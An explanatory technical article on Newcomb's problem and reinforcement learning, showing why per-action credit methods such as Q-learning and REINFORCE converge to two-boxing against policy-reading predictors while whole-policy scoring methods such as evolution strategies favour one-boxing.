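# Selecting whole policies by their total returns as a way to get AI systems that one-box

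## Newcomb's problem and the two ways of scoring an agent

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment about a choice whose payoff depends on an earlier prediction of that choice. The physicist William Newcomb formulated it, the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and philosophers have since used it to test theories of rational choice. Machine-learning researchers have a more practical interest in it, because software often deals with people and programs that already know how it tends to act, and the way it is trained affects how well it does against them. One training method, per-action credit assignment, makes single actions more or less probable according to the rewards that followed them. Another, whole-policy scoring, runs many complete agents, adds up what each one earned and keeps the best. The two methods can produce opposite behavior in Newcomb's problem.

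### The problem and its payoffs

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the forecast was one-boxing and nothing if it was two-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

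*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses smaller sums, with 10 or 0 in the opaque box and 5 in the transparent box.

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000, or 10 | $0, or 0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000, or 15 | $1,000, or 5 |

The smaller scale keeps the structure of the problem, but the predictor must be more accurate for one-boxing to pay more on average. Suppose the forecast is right with probability q, whichever way the agent chooses. One-boxers then average 10q and two-boxers average 15 − 10q, so one-boxers average more only if q is above 0.75. With the dollar sums, the threshold is 0.5005.

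Causal decision theorists recommend two-boxing because the opaque box is already full or empty, the agent can't change that now, and taking both boxes pays 5 more in either case.

Evidential decision theorists usually recommend one-boxing, because they treat each action as evidence about the forecast. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in the version that *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses, one-boxing has an expected payoff of 9.9 and two-boxing has 5.1.

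Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, also favors one-boxing. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines it as a theory in which the agent ranks whole mappings from observations to actions, using the beliefs it held before observing anything. A mapping that includes one-boxing ranks higher because a reliable predictor fills the box for agents who follow it.

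Philosophers still disagree about whether one-boxing is rational. Its defenders point out that one-boxers end up richer, and causal theorists reply that the problem simply rewards irrational people. Philosophers agree more about what to do beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal theorist can accept that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, while still calling the act of one-boxing irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that an agent who reasons causally would gladly sign a binding commitment to one-box if it were offered before the predictor made the forecast.

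A developer who trains an agent before any predictor has examined it is in that earlier position. If the developer expects such predictors and wants high payoffs, they have a reason to produce a one-boxer, whichever theory of the act is correct. The agent's reasoning does not matter for this purpose, because a one-boxing disposition is a standing tendency to take only the opaque box, and a program with a single fixed instruction can have it.

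### Environments that respond to a policy

A policy is the full rule that gives an agent's action for every observation it may receive. The rule can involve chance, in which case it gives a probability for each action; the usual notation is π(a | s), the probability that policy π assigns to action a in state s. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. The return is the total reward that the agent collects, usually with later rewards counting for less. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, writes it as

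G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. Newcomb's problem has a single decision, so the return is just the payoff from the boxes and the discount makes no difference.

Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error, normally assumes that the environment is a Markov decision process, where the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and the action taken. Two agents that take the same action in the same state therefore have the same chance of each outcome, even if one of them almost never takes that action.

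A predictor breaks this assumption, so Bell and colleagues define a wider class of environments that can include one. Their Newcomblike decision process has the states, actions, transition function T, reward function R and discount factor of a Markov decision process, but T and R also take the agent's policy π as an input. The reward for action a in state s is R(s, a, π), which is defined even if π never selects a. For example, the reward for two-boxing is 15 for an agent that always one-boxes.

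Bell and colleagues use a self-driving car as their motivating example. Its developers let it choose at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, and other drivers cannot tell which it has chosen. Careful driving will probably look good in this trial, since it prevents accidents and makes trips only slightly longer. But if the developers then put many careful cars on the road, other drivers will learn that these cars give way and start to cut them off. Careful driving will then be much slower than it was in the trial, and it will lose some of its safety benefit. Bell and colleagues cite reports that human drivers already bully cautious automated cars. They expect most real environments to be only partly Newcomblike, because most of what surrounds a car reacts to its actions rather than its policy.

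Newcomb's problem is close to the smallest possible case, with one state and two actions. Let p be the probability that the agent one-boxes. In the version that Bell and colleagues formalize, the opaque box is full with probability p, whichever action the agent then takes. One-boxing pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5. Two-boxing therefore pays 5 more under any fixed policy, but the policy with the highest expected return is to one-box every time.

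This formalization assumes a policy-reading predictor, which responds to the agent's action probabilities. For example, if a program one-boxes with probability 0.7, the predictor inspects its code, or runs it many times to estimate that probability, and then fills the box with probability 0.7. The predictor does not know which action the program will draw in the end.

An action-tracking predictor correctly forecasts the agent's action. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the limiting case, in which the agent is deterministic and the predictor has a perfect model of it. The program with the 0.7 probability could also face such a predictor. If its random numbers come from a generator and the predictor has the generator's starting value, the predictor can reproduce the draw. One-boxing then always returns 10 and two-boxing always returns 5.

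Bell and colleagues point out that the action-tracking version, with a fixed accuracy and no way for the agent to randomize unpredictably, fits into an ordinary Markov decision process. They consider the policy-reading version more realistic for AI, since a program can at least act pseudo-randomly while its source code reveals the probabilities. The two versions are equivalent for an agent that never randomizes, because its policy determines its action. The difference matters in training because learners usually randomize, since they have to try actions to find out what rewards they bring.

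### Methods that credit actions

Q-learning is the best-known method of this type. It keeps a table with one number, the Q-value, for each pair of state and action. The number is an estimate of the return that follows when the agent takes that action in that state. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, and occasionally it tries another. After each action it changes a single entry:

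Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. In Newcomb's problem no next state follows, so the last term drops out. If the entry for one-boxing is 4, α is 0.1, and the agent one-boxes and finds the box full, that entry rises to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6, and the entry for two-boxing stays the same. No entry holds the average payoff of the whole policy. Bell and colleagues prove that value-based learners of this sort can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which is one where each chosen action is best given how the environment has responded to that policy.

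REINFORCE, the basic form of a family called policy-gradient methods, does without the table. The policy has adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, which determine the action probabilities. The procedure runs an episode, records the actions drawn and the return, and then shifts the parameters to make those actions more probable, in proportion to the return. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, write the average step as

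E[ R(a) ∇ log p(a; θ) ]

where a is the sequence of actions drawn, R(a) is the return, and ∇ log p(a; θ) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that sequence more likely. In practice programmers usually subtract a baseline, roughly the typical return, so that a poor result makes the actions less probable.

REINFORCE credits the actions an agent sampled, not its whole policy, even though it uses the return of a complete episode. If an agent with p = 0.5 one-boxes and receives 10, the update raises the probability of one-boxing. The procedure never runs an agent with p = 0.6 to see how it would have fared.

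### Methods that score complete policies

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of alternative policies, runs each one, and scores its performance as a whole. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 1999) illustrates this with a grid of 25 squares. The agent starts in one corner, moves right or down, and receives the number on each square it visits as a reward. Each policy is a list of 25 moves, one for each square. The algorithm runs each policy until the agent leaves the grid, then adds up the rewards; five sample policies score 8, 9, 17, 11 and 16. It then copies policies with a probability proportional to their scores, so a policy with twice the average score leaves two copies on average. Finally, it exchanges segments between the copies, changes a few entries at random, and repeats the process with the new population.

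No single move receives a score in this procedure. A bad move becomes rarer only because the policies that contain it leave fewer copies.

The two ways of scoring an agent are better distinguished by what gets the credit, a whole policy or its parts, than by when the credit arrives. *Evolutionary Algorithms*, a section of an artificial-intelligence textbook, distinguishes them by timing, saying that evolutionary methods wait until the agent has finished while the alternative is to learn after every action. Q-learning fits that description of the alternative, but REINFORCE also waits for the end of the episode. An evolutionary method can also score parts of a policy. In the learning classifier systems that Moriarty and colleagues describe, each member of the population is one if-then rule with its own strength.

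An evolution strategy applies the same idea to the parameters of a neural network. The version in Salimans and colleagues repeats three steps:

1. Add random noise εᵢ, scaled by a constant σ, to the current parameters θ, and do this n times to obtain n slightly different policies.
2. Run each policy for an episode and record its return Fᵢ.
3. Move the current parameters toward the noise that went with high returns: θ ← θ + α (1/nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ.

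The formula in the third step uses only the return from each episode, not the actions taken during it.

Salimans and colleagues show that this update has nearly the same mathematical form as the REINFORCE update, and they describe the two as quite similar ways of smoothing a decision problem. REINFORCE adds random variation to the actions, while an evolution strategy adds it to the parameters. In an ordinary environment, the choice between them matters mostly for statistical efficiency. When a predictor reads the policy, the choice also matters because changing the parameters can change what the predictor reads, while sampling a different action from the same policy cannot.

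Population-based training combines both kinds of scoring. It trains a group of networks in parallel, and *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) divides the work into four operations. "Step" improves each network by gradient-based learning. "Eval" measures its performance, for instance as mean return per episode. "Exploit" lets a network copy the weights and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) of a better-performing one, and "explore" randomly varies the copied hyperparameters. "Step" is the inner loop, and the other three operations form an outer loop that selects among the networks. If the inner loop runs REINFORCE, each network is trained on per-action credit at every step and compared with others on total performance at every copying. In Newcomb's problem, these two pressures may favor different choices.

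Meta-learning also has two loops, but its outer loop adjusts how a learner learns. It may change the starting parameters, the learning rate or the update rule. For example, an outer loop could try many starting tables for a Q-learner, let each learner play 1,000 rounds of Newcomb's problem, and keep the table that led to the highest total payoff. Each candidate is then a learner together with everything it does while learning. An evolutionary outer loop compares complete learners, whereas one that applies REINFORCE to the whole 1,000 rounds still credits the sampled actions.

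Applied to Newcomb's problem, the scores measure different things:

| Procedure | What receives the score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | One action in one state | Recent payoffs after that action |
| REINFORCE | The actions drawn in an episode | The payoff that followed them |
| Evolutionary algorithm | A complete policy | Its payoff, whichever boxes it took |
| Evolution strategy | A complete set of parameters | The payoff of the policy they define |
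| Population-based training, outer loop | A network with its hyperparameters | Its mean payoff per episode |
| Meta-learning, evolutionary outer loop | A learner | Its total payoff while learning |

Which of these procedures produces one-boxers, under what conditions, and is the result worth having?

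## Why credit for single actions leads to two-boxing

Against a policy-reading predictor, an agent that one-boxes with probability p averages 10p when it one-boxes and 10p + 5 when it two-boxes. Its policy as a whole therefore earns

V(p) = p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

This total rises from 5 at p = 0 to 10 at p = 1, but under any fixed policy, two-boxing returns 5 more than one-boxing.

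A Q-learner makes this comparison. Suppose it prefers one-boxing and two-boxes in one round out of ten, so p = 0.9. If it keeps to this policy long enough, its entry for one-boxing settles at about 9 and its entry for two-boxing at about 14, and it averages 9.5 per round. It then switches to two-boxing, because that entry is higher, and one-boxes in one round out of ten. The predictor now fills the box a tenth of the time. The entries settle at 1 and 6, and the average payoff drops to 5.5. Two-boxing still has the higher entry, so the agent does not switch back.

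Both sets of entries were accurate. Two-boxing was worth 14 to an agent that rarely did it. But the agent used this number to decide whether to two-box most of the time, and the table had no entry for what that would earn.

### The theorem on ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues prove that this is a general feature of learners that assign values to actions. They write q_π(a | s) for the true expected return of taking action a in state s, given that the agent follows policy π otherwise and that the environment responds to π. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in every state under consideration,

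supp π(· | s) ⊆ argmax_a q_π(a | s)

The left side is the support, the set of actions that the policy takes with positive probability. The right side is the set of actions with the highest q-value. In Newcomb's problem, q_π is 10p for one-boxing and 10p + 5 for two-boxing, so for any p the right side contains only two-boxing. The only strongly ratifiable policy is therefore to always two-box.

The term comes from ratificationism, a doctrine in decision theory. Roughly, under this doctrine a decision is rational only if every act it leads to maximizes expected utility once the agent takes the decision itself into account. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act. Philosophers still dispute whether rationality requires ratifiability, but the theorem holds either way because it concerns which policies a learner can converge to.

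Theorem 2 applies to any agent that meets two conditions:

1. It is greedy in the limit. The probability that it takes an action whose Q-value falls short of the best one, by any fixed margin, goes to zero.
2. Its Q-values are accurate in the limit. If its policy converges to some π∞, then its Q-values converge to the true values under π∞.

If such an agent's policy converges, it converges to one that is strongly ratifiable on the states the agent visits infinitely often.

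To prove this, suppose the policy converged to one-boxing every time. By the second condition, the Q-values would approach 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing. By the first condition, the probability of two-boxing would then have to approach 1, which contradicts the assumption. Any mixture leads to the same contradiction. At p = 0.6, for example, the Q-values would approach 6 and 11, so the agent would again move toward two-boxing. Only p = 0 avoids the contradiction, because the Q-values are then 0 and 5 and the agent already takes the action with the higher value.

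The second condition requires an accurate value even for an action that the agent has almost given up, so the agent must keep trying two-boxing forever, though it may do so less and less often. Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning and two close relatives, SARSA and Expected SARSA, meet the condition if they explore in this way, use suitable learning rates and store their values in a table. The environment must also be continuous, meaning that a small change in the agent's probabilities changes the outcomes only slightly. The theorem also covers neural networks, as long as their estimates converge to the true values.

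A strongly ratifiable policy always exists in a continuous environment, and sometimes it is also the best policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts which of two cities the agent will be in and goes there. An agent that reliably picks one city always meets him. Choosing by a fair coin is the best policy and the only strongly ratifiable one. Per-action learning therefore does not always go wrong when the environment responds to the agent's policy. It goes wrong in Newcomb's problem because two-boxing looks better under every policy, yet the more often the agent two-boxes, the less likely the predictor is to fill the opaque box.

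Two-boxing keeps the same advantage over one-boxing when the predictor is less accurate. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) models a predictor that reads p but makes mistakes. It forecasts one-boxing with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p), where q is its accuracy. For a given p, two-boxing still returns 5 more than one-boxing on the present scale, because the box is equally likely to be full whichever action the agent takes. However, the value of the policy rises with p whenever q exceeds 0.75.

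Aryal and colleagues used a transparent box worth 1 instead of 5, which lowers the threshold to 0.55. They built an agent that computes the expected payoff of each policy on a grid and draws its action from the best one. It one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above the threshold and two-boxed when it was below. The agent already had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it only had to plan. The result shows that an agent that compares policies can one-box with these payoffs, but not how an agent could learn to do so.

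Researchers in performative reinforcement learning draw a similar distinction. They study systems, such as recommendation engines, whose deployment changes the environment that produces their later data. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a policy performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it brings about. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the performatively optimal policy, which has the highest return once the environment has responded to it. Two-boxing is performatively stable in Newcomb's problem, but one-boxing is performatively optimal.

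Mandal's results supplement Theorem 2, which applies only if the learner's policy converges. Mandal analyzes a version of Hedge, an algorithm that raises the probability of each action exponentially with the payoffs credited to it. He measures how much more another policy would have earned if the environments had stayed as the deployed policies made them. In a problem with one state, this gap goes to zero at a rate of 1/√T after T deployments, even if the environment responds discontinuously.

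In Newcomb's problem, the guarantee leads to two-boxing. In the environment created by a policy that one-boxes with probability p, two-boxing would earn 10p + 5, while the policy itself earns 5p + 5. The gap is 5p, so an algorithm that drives the average gap to zero must also drive the average probability of one-boxing to zero.

### Learners that stop exploring and learners that never settle

The theorem may not apply to an agent that stops exploring, because the agent never finds out what two-boxing would pay. Bell and colleagues call a policy weakly ratifiable if all the actions it takes with positive probability have the same q-value. This definition does not restrict the q-values of actions the policy never takes, so every deterministic policy qualifies, including one-boxing every time. They state in Theorem 5 that a limit policy need only be weakly ratifiable if the Q-values are accurate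 only for actions the agent takes infinitely often.

For example, a Q-learner that never explores and starts with entries of 4 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing will one-box. The predictor fills the opaque box, and the one-boxing entry climbs toward 10 while the two-boxing entry stays at 0. If the agent instead starts with 3 for one-boxing and 4 for two-boxing, it two-boxes, finds the opaque box empty and receives 5. The two-boxing entry climbs toward 5, and the agent never tries one-boxing.

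An agent that starts out two-boxing can also switch to one-boxing if its starting entry for one-boxing is high enough. Suppose the entries start at 7 for one-boxing and 8 for two-boxing. The agent two-boxes at first, but the payoffs of 5 pull the two-boxing entry below 7. The agent then switches to one-boxing and stays there. Without exploration, a Q-learner in this problem ends up one-boxing if its entry for one-boxing starts above 5 or above its entry for two-boxing.

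This is a fragile way to get a one-boxer. The agent holds the best policy only because its table undervalues two-boxing, and renewed exploration would correct the table. At a learning rate of 0.1, about eleven trials of two-boxing with a full box would raise the entry for two-boxing from 0 to above 10, and the agent would then abandon one-boxing. In some other problems, the best policy is not even weakly ratifiable. Bell and colleagues give an example in which the best policy takes the first of two actions with probability 0.505, although that action always yields 1 more than the other.

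Some learners never converge to any policy. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest Q-value except in a small share of random trials. It cannot converge in Death in Damascus if it keeps exploring, because it never chooses the two actions with equal probability. Softmax agents make an action more probable the higher its Q-value, so they can learn mixtures. In experiments, they usually converged if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which learning pushes the agent away from the only ratifiable policy, and they proved that a broad class of softmax agents almost surely never converges there.

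An ε-greedy agent can settle on a policy in Newcomb's problem, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will. If the agent tries two-boxing when the box is full, it receives 15, which can raise its estimated value of two-boxing above that of one-boxing and make it switch. The predictor then leaves the box empty, so two-boxing pays 5, its estimated value falls, and the agent switches back. An agent in this cycle can one-box in nearly all rounds even though its policy never converges, which is one way Q-learners cooperate by accident.

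### Policy gradients and long episodes

Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods to later work. REINFORCE might seem a better candidate for learning to one-box, since it has no table of action values and uses the return of a complete episode. The simplest way to check is to let p itself be the parameter. The update multiplies the return by the slope of the log-probability of the action drawn, which is 1/p for one-boxing and −1/(1 − p) for two-boxing. At p = 0.5 the slopes are 2 and −2, and four outcomes are equally likely:

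| Action drawn | Opaque box | Return | Push on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | Full | 10 | +20 |
| One-boxing | Empty | 0 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | Full | 15 | −30 |
| Two-boxing | Empty | 5 | −10 |

The average push is −5. One-boxing with a full box does raise p, but two-boxing with a full box lowers it by more. The result is the same for every p strictly between 0 and 1:

p × 10p × (1/p) − (1 − p) × (10p + 5) × 1/(1 − p) = 10p − (10p + 5) = −5

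Subtracting a baseline from the return makes the updates less noisy but leaves this average unchanged.

The true slope of V(p) = 5 + 5p is +5, so REINFORCE moves in the wrong direction on average. It leaves out the effect of p on the box because its derivation assumes that the policy's parameters do not affect the environment's probabilities, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Mandal proves a related result for performative problems in general, that a policy has local stability, a weaker form of performative stability, if and only if no small change in it would raise its return with the environment held fixed. In Newcomb's problem this condition holds only at p = 0.

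In practice, the parameters are rarely the probabilities themselves. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) uses REINFORCE to train a softmax policy with one parameter for each action. After each draw, the chosen action's parameter changes by α × R × (1 − π), where R is the return from that point on and π is the action's probability. The other actions' parameters change in the opposite direction. In Newcomb's problem, the average change in the one-boxing parameter is −5αp(1 − p), which is again negative for every p between 0 and 1.

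The factor p(1 − p) makes learning very slow when p is near 0 or 1. An agent at p = 0.99 moves away from one-boxing about 640 times more slowly than an agent at p = 0.5, because it rarely tries two-boxing and so has few chances to learn from it. A developer who starts with a near-certain one-boxer and trains it briefly could therefore mistake a slow decline in one-boxing for stability.

Longer episodes do not help. Suppose that an episode consists of 100 rounds, the predictor reads the same fixed p before each round, and REINFORCE credits every action with the total payoff of all 100. The action drawn in one round does not affect the payoffs in the other 99, so those payoffs add noise to the update without changing its average. REINFORCE's estimate of the slope averages −500, while the true slope of the total payoff is +500.

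A longer episode does matter when an action affects later rounds. If a predictor fills the box whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round, one-boxing gives up 5 now and brings 10 in the next round, so a learner with a discount factor above 0.5 will learn to one-box. But because this predictor responds to past actions, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with the last choice as its state. When the predictor reads the policy instead, extending the return over more rounds still assigns credit to the sampled actions.

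The 2026 post *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports the same pressure in a language model, Kimi K2.6, trained to play the prisoner's dilemma against copies of itself. Each player receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 2 and the cooperator loses 1. A copy with the same weights cooperates with the same probability p but draws its action independently, so it acts like a policy-reading predictor. Cooperating earns 2p − 1 on average and defecting earns 2p, so defecting is better by 1 at every p. But the policy as a whole earns p on average, so it does best by always cooperating.

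The experimenters sampled 16 responses to each prompt and graded each response by the average points its choice would earn against the other 15. They reinforced each response according to how far its grade was above or below the group average. Each response included all of the model's reasoning as well as its choice, so each update credited a long sequence of text. But a cooperating response could never score above its group's average, and a defecting response could never score below it. The training ran for 70 steps on 32 prompts, until it converged.

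Training also changed the model's answers to questions outside the game. In 1,000 samples, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as before to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On 130 benchmark questions about attitudes to decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with evidential theory to agreeing only with causal theory, and 2 changed the other way. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, the model answered yes in 18 of 20 samples, up from none before training.

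This is good evidence that the pressure can change a large model's statements about decision theory, but weak evidence about how much ordinary training changes them. The experimenters chose an environment where the effect would be easy to observe. They say the pressure may be much weaker and noisier in more general multi-agent training, and that developers might easily override it with other training.

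### When the forecast follows the action

Some writers on internet forums have claimed the opposite, that reinforcement learning leads to one-boxing because it earns more money. They are right about an action-tracking predictor. In that case one-boxing returns 10 and two-boxing returns 5, and an ordinary Q-learner will learn this quickly.

Many predictors could fall between the two types. A predictor might know an agent's probabilities and also have some evidence about how this particular draw will come out. Bell and colleagues discuss the two pure cases, but a short calculation, which is not theirs, covers the mixed ones. Let λ be the chance that the forecast copies the action actually taken. Otherwise, with probability 1 − λ, the forecast is an independent draw from the policy. The average payoffs are

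One-boxing: 10[λ + (1 − λ)p]

Two-boxing: 10(1 − λ)p + 5

The terms with p cancel when one subtracts the second from the first, which leaves a gap of 10λ − 5.

| λ | Payoff of one-boxing | Payoff of two-boxing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10p | 10p + 5 | −5 |
| 0.25 | 7.5p + 2.5 | 7.5p + 5 | −2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5p + 5 | 5p + 5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.5p + 7.5 | 2.5p + 5 | +2.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | +5 |

Per-action learning favors one-boxing when λ is above one half and two-boxing when λ is below it. The average REINFORCE slope in p is also 10λ − 5. The value of the whole policy is 5 + 5p in every row, because the predictor forecasts one-boxing with overall probability p whether it copies the draw or makes its own. The best policy is therefore to one-box with certainty at every λ, even where per-action learning favors two-boxing.

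The forum claim is compatible with Theorem 2. The theorem holds for every λ, but when λ is above one half, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to one-box. People who say that reinforcement learning one-boxes usually assume a predictor that gets each choice right, while Bell and colleagues formalize one that knows only the probability of each choice.

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the action-tracking case with a fixed forecast accuracy. Their agent was an underwater robot deciding whether to repair a leak, where repairing corresponded to one-boxing. The robot gained twice as much from a correct forecast of repair as it could save by not repairing, the same ratio as 10 to 5. They ran a SARSA learner and a learner that averaged past rewards for 10,000 rounds each, over 50 runs. Both learned to repair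 when the accuracy was well above 0.75 and not to repair when it was well below. Near 0.75, the SARSA learner chose more or less at random.

This agrees with the calculation. If the forecast copies the action with probability λ and otherwise comes from a fair coin, its accuracy is (1 + λ)/2, so λ = 0.5 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.75. But accuracy alone does not determine what the agent learns. If the forecast is 0.9 accurate whichever action the agent takes, one-boxing is ahead by 3. If the predictor instead bases its forecast on the policy and is wrong a tenth of the time, like the one in Aryal and colleagues, two-boxing is ahead by 5.

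The disagreement also comes from what the learner counts as past experience. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that an agent which repeats whatever has brought high rewards in similar problems ends up following evidential decision theory, which usually recommends one-boxing. Bell and colleagues attribute their contrasting result to the fact that their agents choose policies but assign values to actions. In most earlier work on learning in such problems, the learner assigned values to policies, or to whatever it was choosing.

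Old records can obscure this difference. Suppose an agent plays half its rounds at p = 0.9 and half at p = 0.1, then averages all its payoffs by action. One-boxing averages 8.2 and two-boxing 6.8, even though two-boxing was ahead by 5 in each half, because the agent mostly one-boxed when the box was usually full. One-boxing's lead depends on mixing rounds from different policies. If the agent settles on one policy and keeps exploring, the new rounds will eventually outweigh the old ones and put two-boxing ahead.

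Developers could also raise λ on purpose. A comment under *Reward Seekers Will Probably Behave*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, argues that training usually pulls toward causal decision theory because a learner's actions are random given its policy. The actions therefore normally correlate with the environment only through their effects. The comment suggests that a twin prisoner's dilemma could be an exception if the two copies also share their randomness. With the payoffs used for Kimi, cooperation would then lead by 2λ − 1, so per-action training would favor it once the copies shared their random draws more than half the time. The Kimi experiment compared independent samples, so λ was 0.

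## How scoring whole policies captures the predictor's response

REINFORCE pushes an agent toward two-boxing because it leaves out the policy's effect on the opaque box. Let e be the probability that the box is full. An agent that one-boxes with probability p then averages

W(p, e) = 10e + 5(1 − p)

because it gets the 10 whenever the opaque box is full and the 5 whenever it two-boxes. A policy-reading predictor sets e equal to p, so raising p changes the payoff in two ways:

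| Term | What happens as p rises | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Action term | The agent gives up the transparent box more often | −5 |
| Environment term | The predictor fills the opaque box more often | +10 |
| Total | Both | +5 |

Learners that credit single actions measure only the action term. To learn one-boxing, a training method must also capture the environment term. It can calculate this term from a model of the predictor, or it can run different policies and compare their total returns.

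The two terms also conflict in a game from *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021). On a quarter of turns, the agent sees a button and gains 1 for pushing it or loses 1 for leaving it alone. On the other turns there is no button, and the game runs a copy of the agent to check whether it would have pushed one. The agent loses 1 if it would have and gains 1 if not. Never pushing earns 0.5 per turn on average, and always pushing earns −0.5. When the average reward is differentiated with respect to the probability of pushing, the action term is +0.5 and the environment term is −1.5.

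Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learners, all of which assign credit to single actions, on this game for 100,000 steps. Q-learning averaged −0.45 per turn, and its neural-network version, DQN, averaged −0.47. The two policy-gradient methods, A2C and PPO, averaged −0.50 and −0.24. PPO did best but was still far from the 0.5 that an agent earns by ignoring the button.

### Comparing perturbed policies

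An evolution strategy measures both terms without a model of the predictor. Suppose that p itself is the parameter and that its current value is 0.5. The strategy adds and subtracts 0.1, which gives two candidates, and the predictor reads each one before it plays. Their average payoffs are:

| Source of payoff | Candidate with p = 0.4 | Candidate with p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box | 4 | 6 |
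| Transparent box | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 8 |

The candidate with p = 0.6 gets 1 less from the transparent box and 2 more from the opaque one. Its total is 1 higher for a p that is 0.2 higher, so the estimated slope is +5 and the strategy raises p.

In general, the update of Salimans and colleagues moves the parameters on average in the direction

E[ F(θ + σε) ε ] / σ

where F is the return, as before, and the noise ε has mean 0 and variance 1. In Newcomb's problem, F averages 5 + 5p + 5σε for a candidate at p + σε. Multiplying by ε and averaging leaves 5σ, and dividing by σ gives 5. This holds for any σ, as long as the candidates stay between 0 and 1. REINFORCE, starting from the same p, gets −5.

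*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) concludes that an evolution strategy approximates the policy gradient when σ is small. This is consistent with the point above, because that gradient is the true slope of the return with respect to the parameters, which REINFORCE estimates only in an ordinary environment.

The comparison is noisy because a single episode returns 0, 5, 10 or 15. If each candidate plays once, the difference between their returns has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 7.7. Each would have to play about 240 times for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. Moriarty and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms usually average a policy's score over several trials when outcomes involve chance. An evolution strategy can instead run many pairs of candidates once each, so that the errors average out in the update.

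### Stable and optimal policies

Research on performative prediction makes the same split for models that forecast rather than act. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions change the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and they define

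DPR(θ, θ′) = the average loss of model θ′ on data from D(θ)

A model θ is performatively stable if no θ′ makes DPR(θ, θ′) lower than DPR(θ, θ), and performatively optimal if it minimizes DPR(θ, θ). A test of stability changes the model but keeps the data distribution fixed, so it measures only the action term. A test of optimality also lets the distribution change with the model, which adds the environment term.

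Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A model is given a feature that is +1 or −1 and predicts the probability of heads, which then shifts slightly toward the prediction. If both constants in their formula are 0.2 and the feature is +1, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 0.83, although heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its overconfidence makes the coin more predictable, so its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. A developer who kept retraining the model to match the observed frequencies would end up with the stable one.

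The two solutions are close in this example. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they must be close if the data respond smoothly to the model and the loss meets certain conditions, including strong convexity, which means that the loss curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The theorem does not apply to Newcomb's problem, because the average payoff for any fixed state of the box is a straight line in p. There, the stable policy (p = 0) and the optimal policy (p = 1) are as far apart as two policies can be.

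A learner at a stable point has no evidence that anything is wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), an overview of the field, compares stable points to echo chambers for this reason. A committed two-boxer finds the opaque box empty every time and correctly concludes that taking only that box would have paid nothing.

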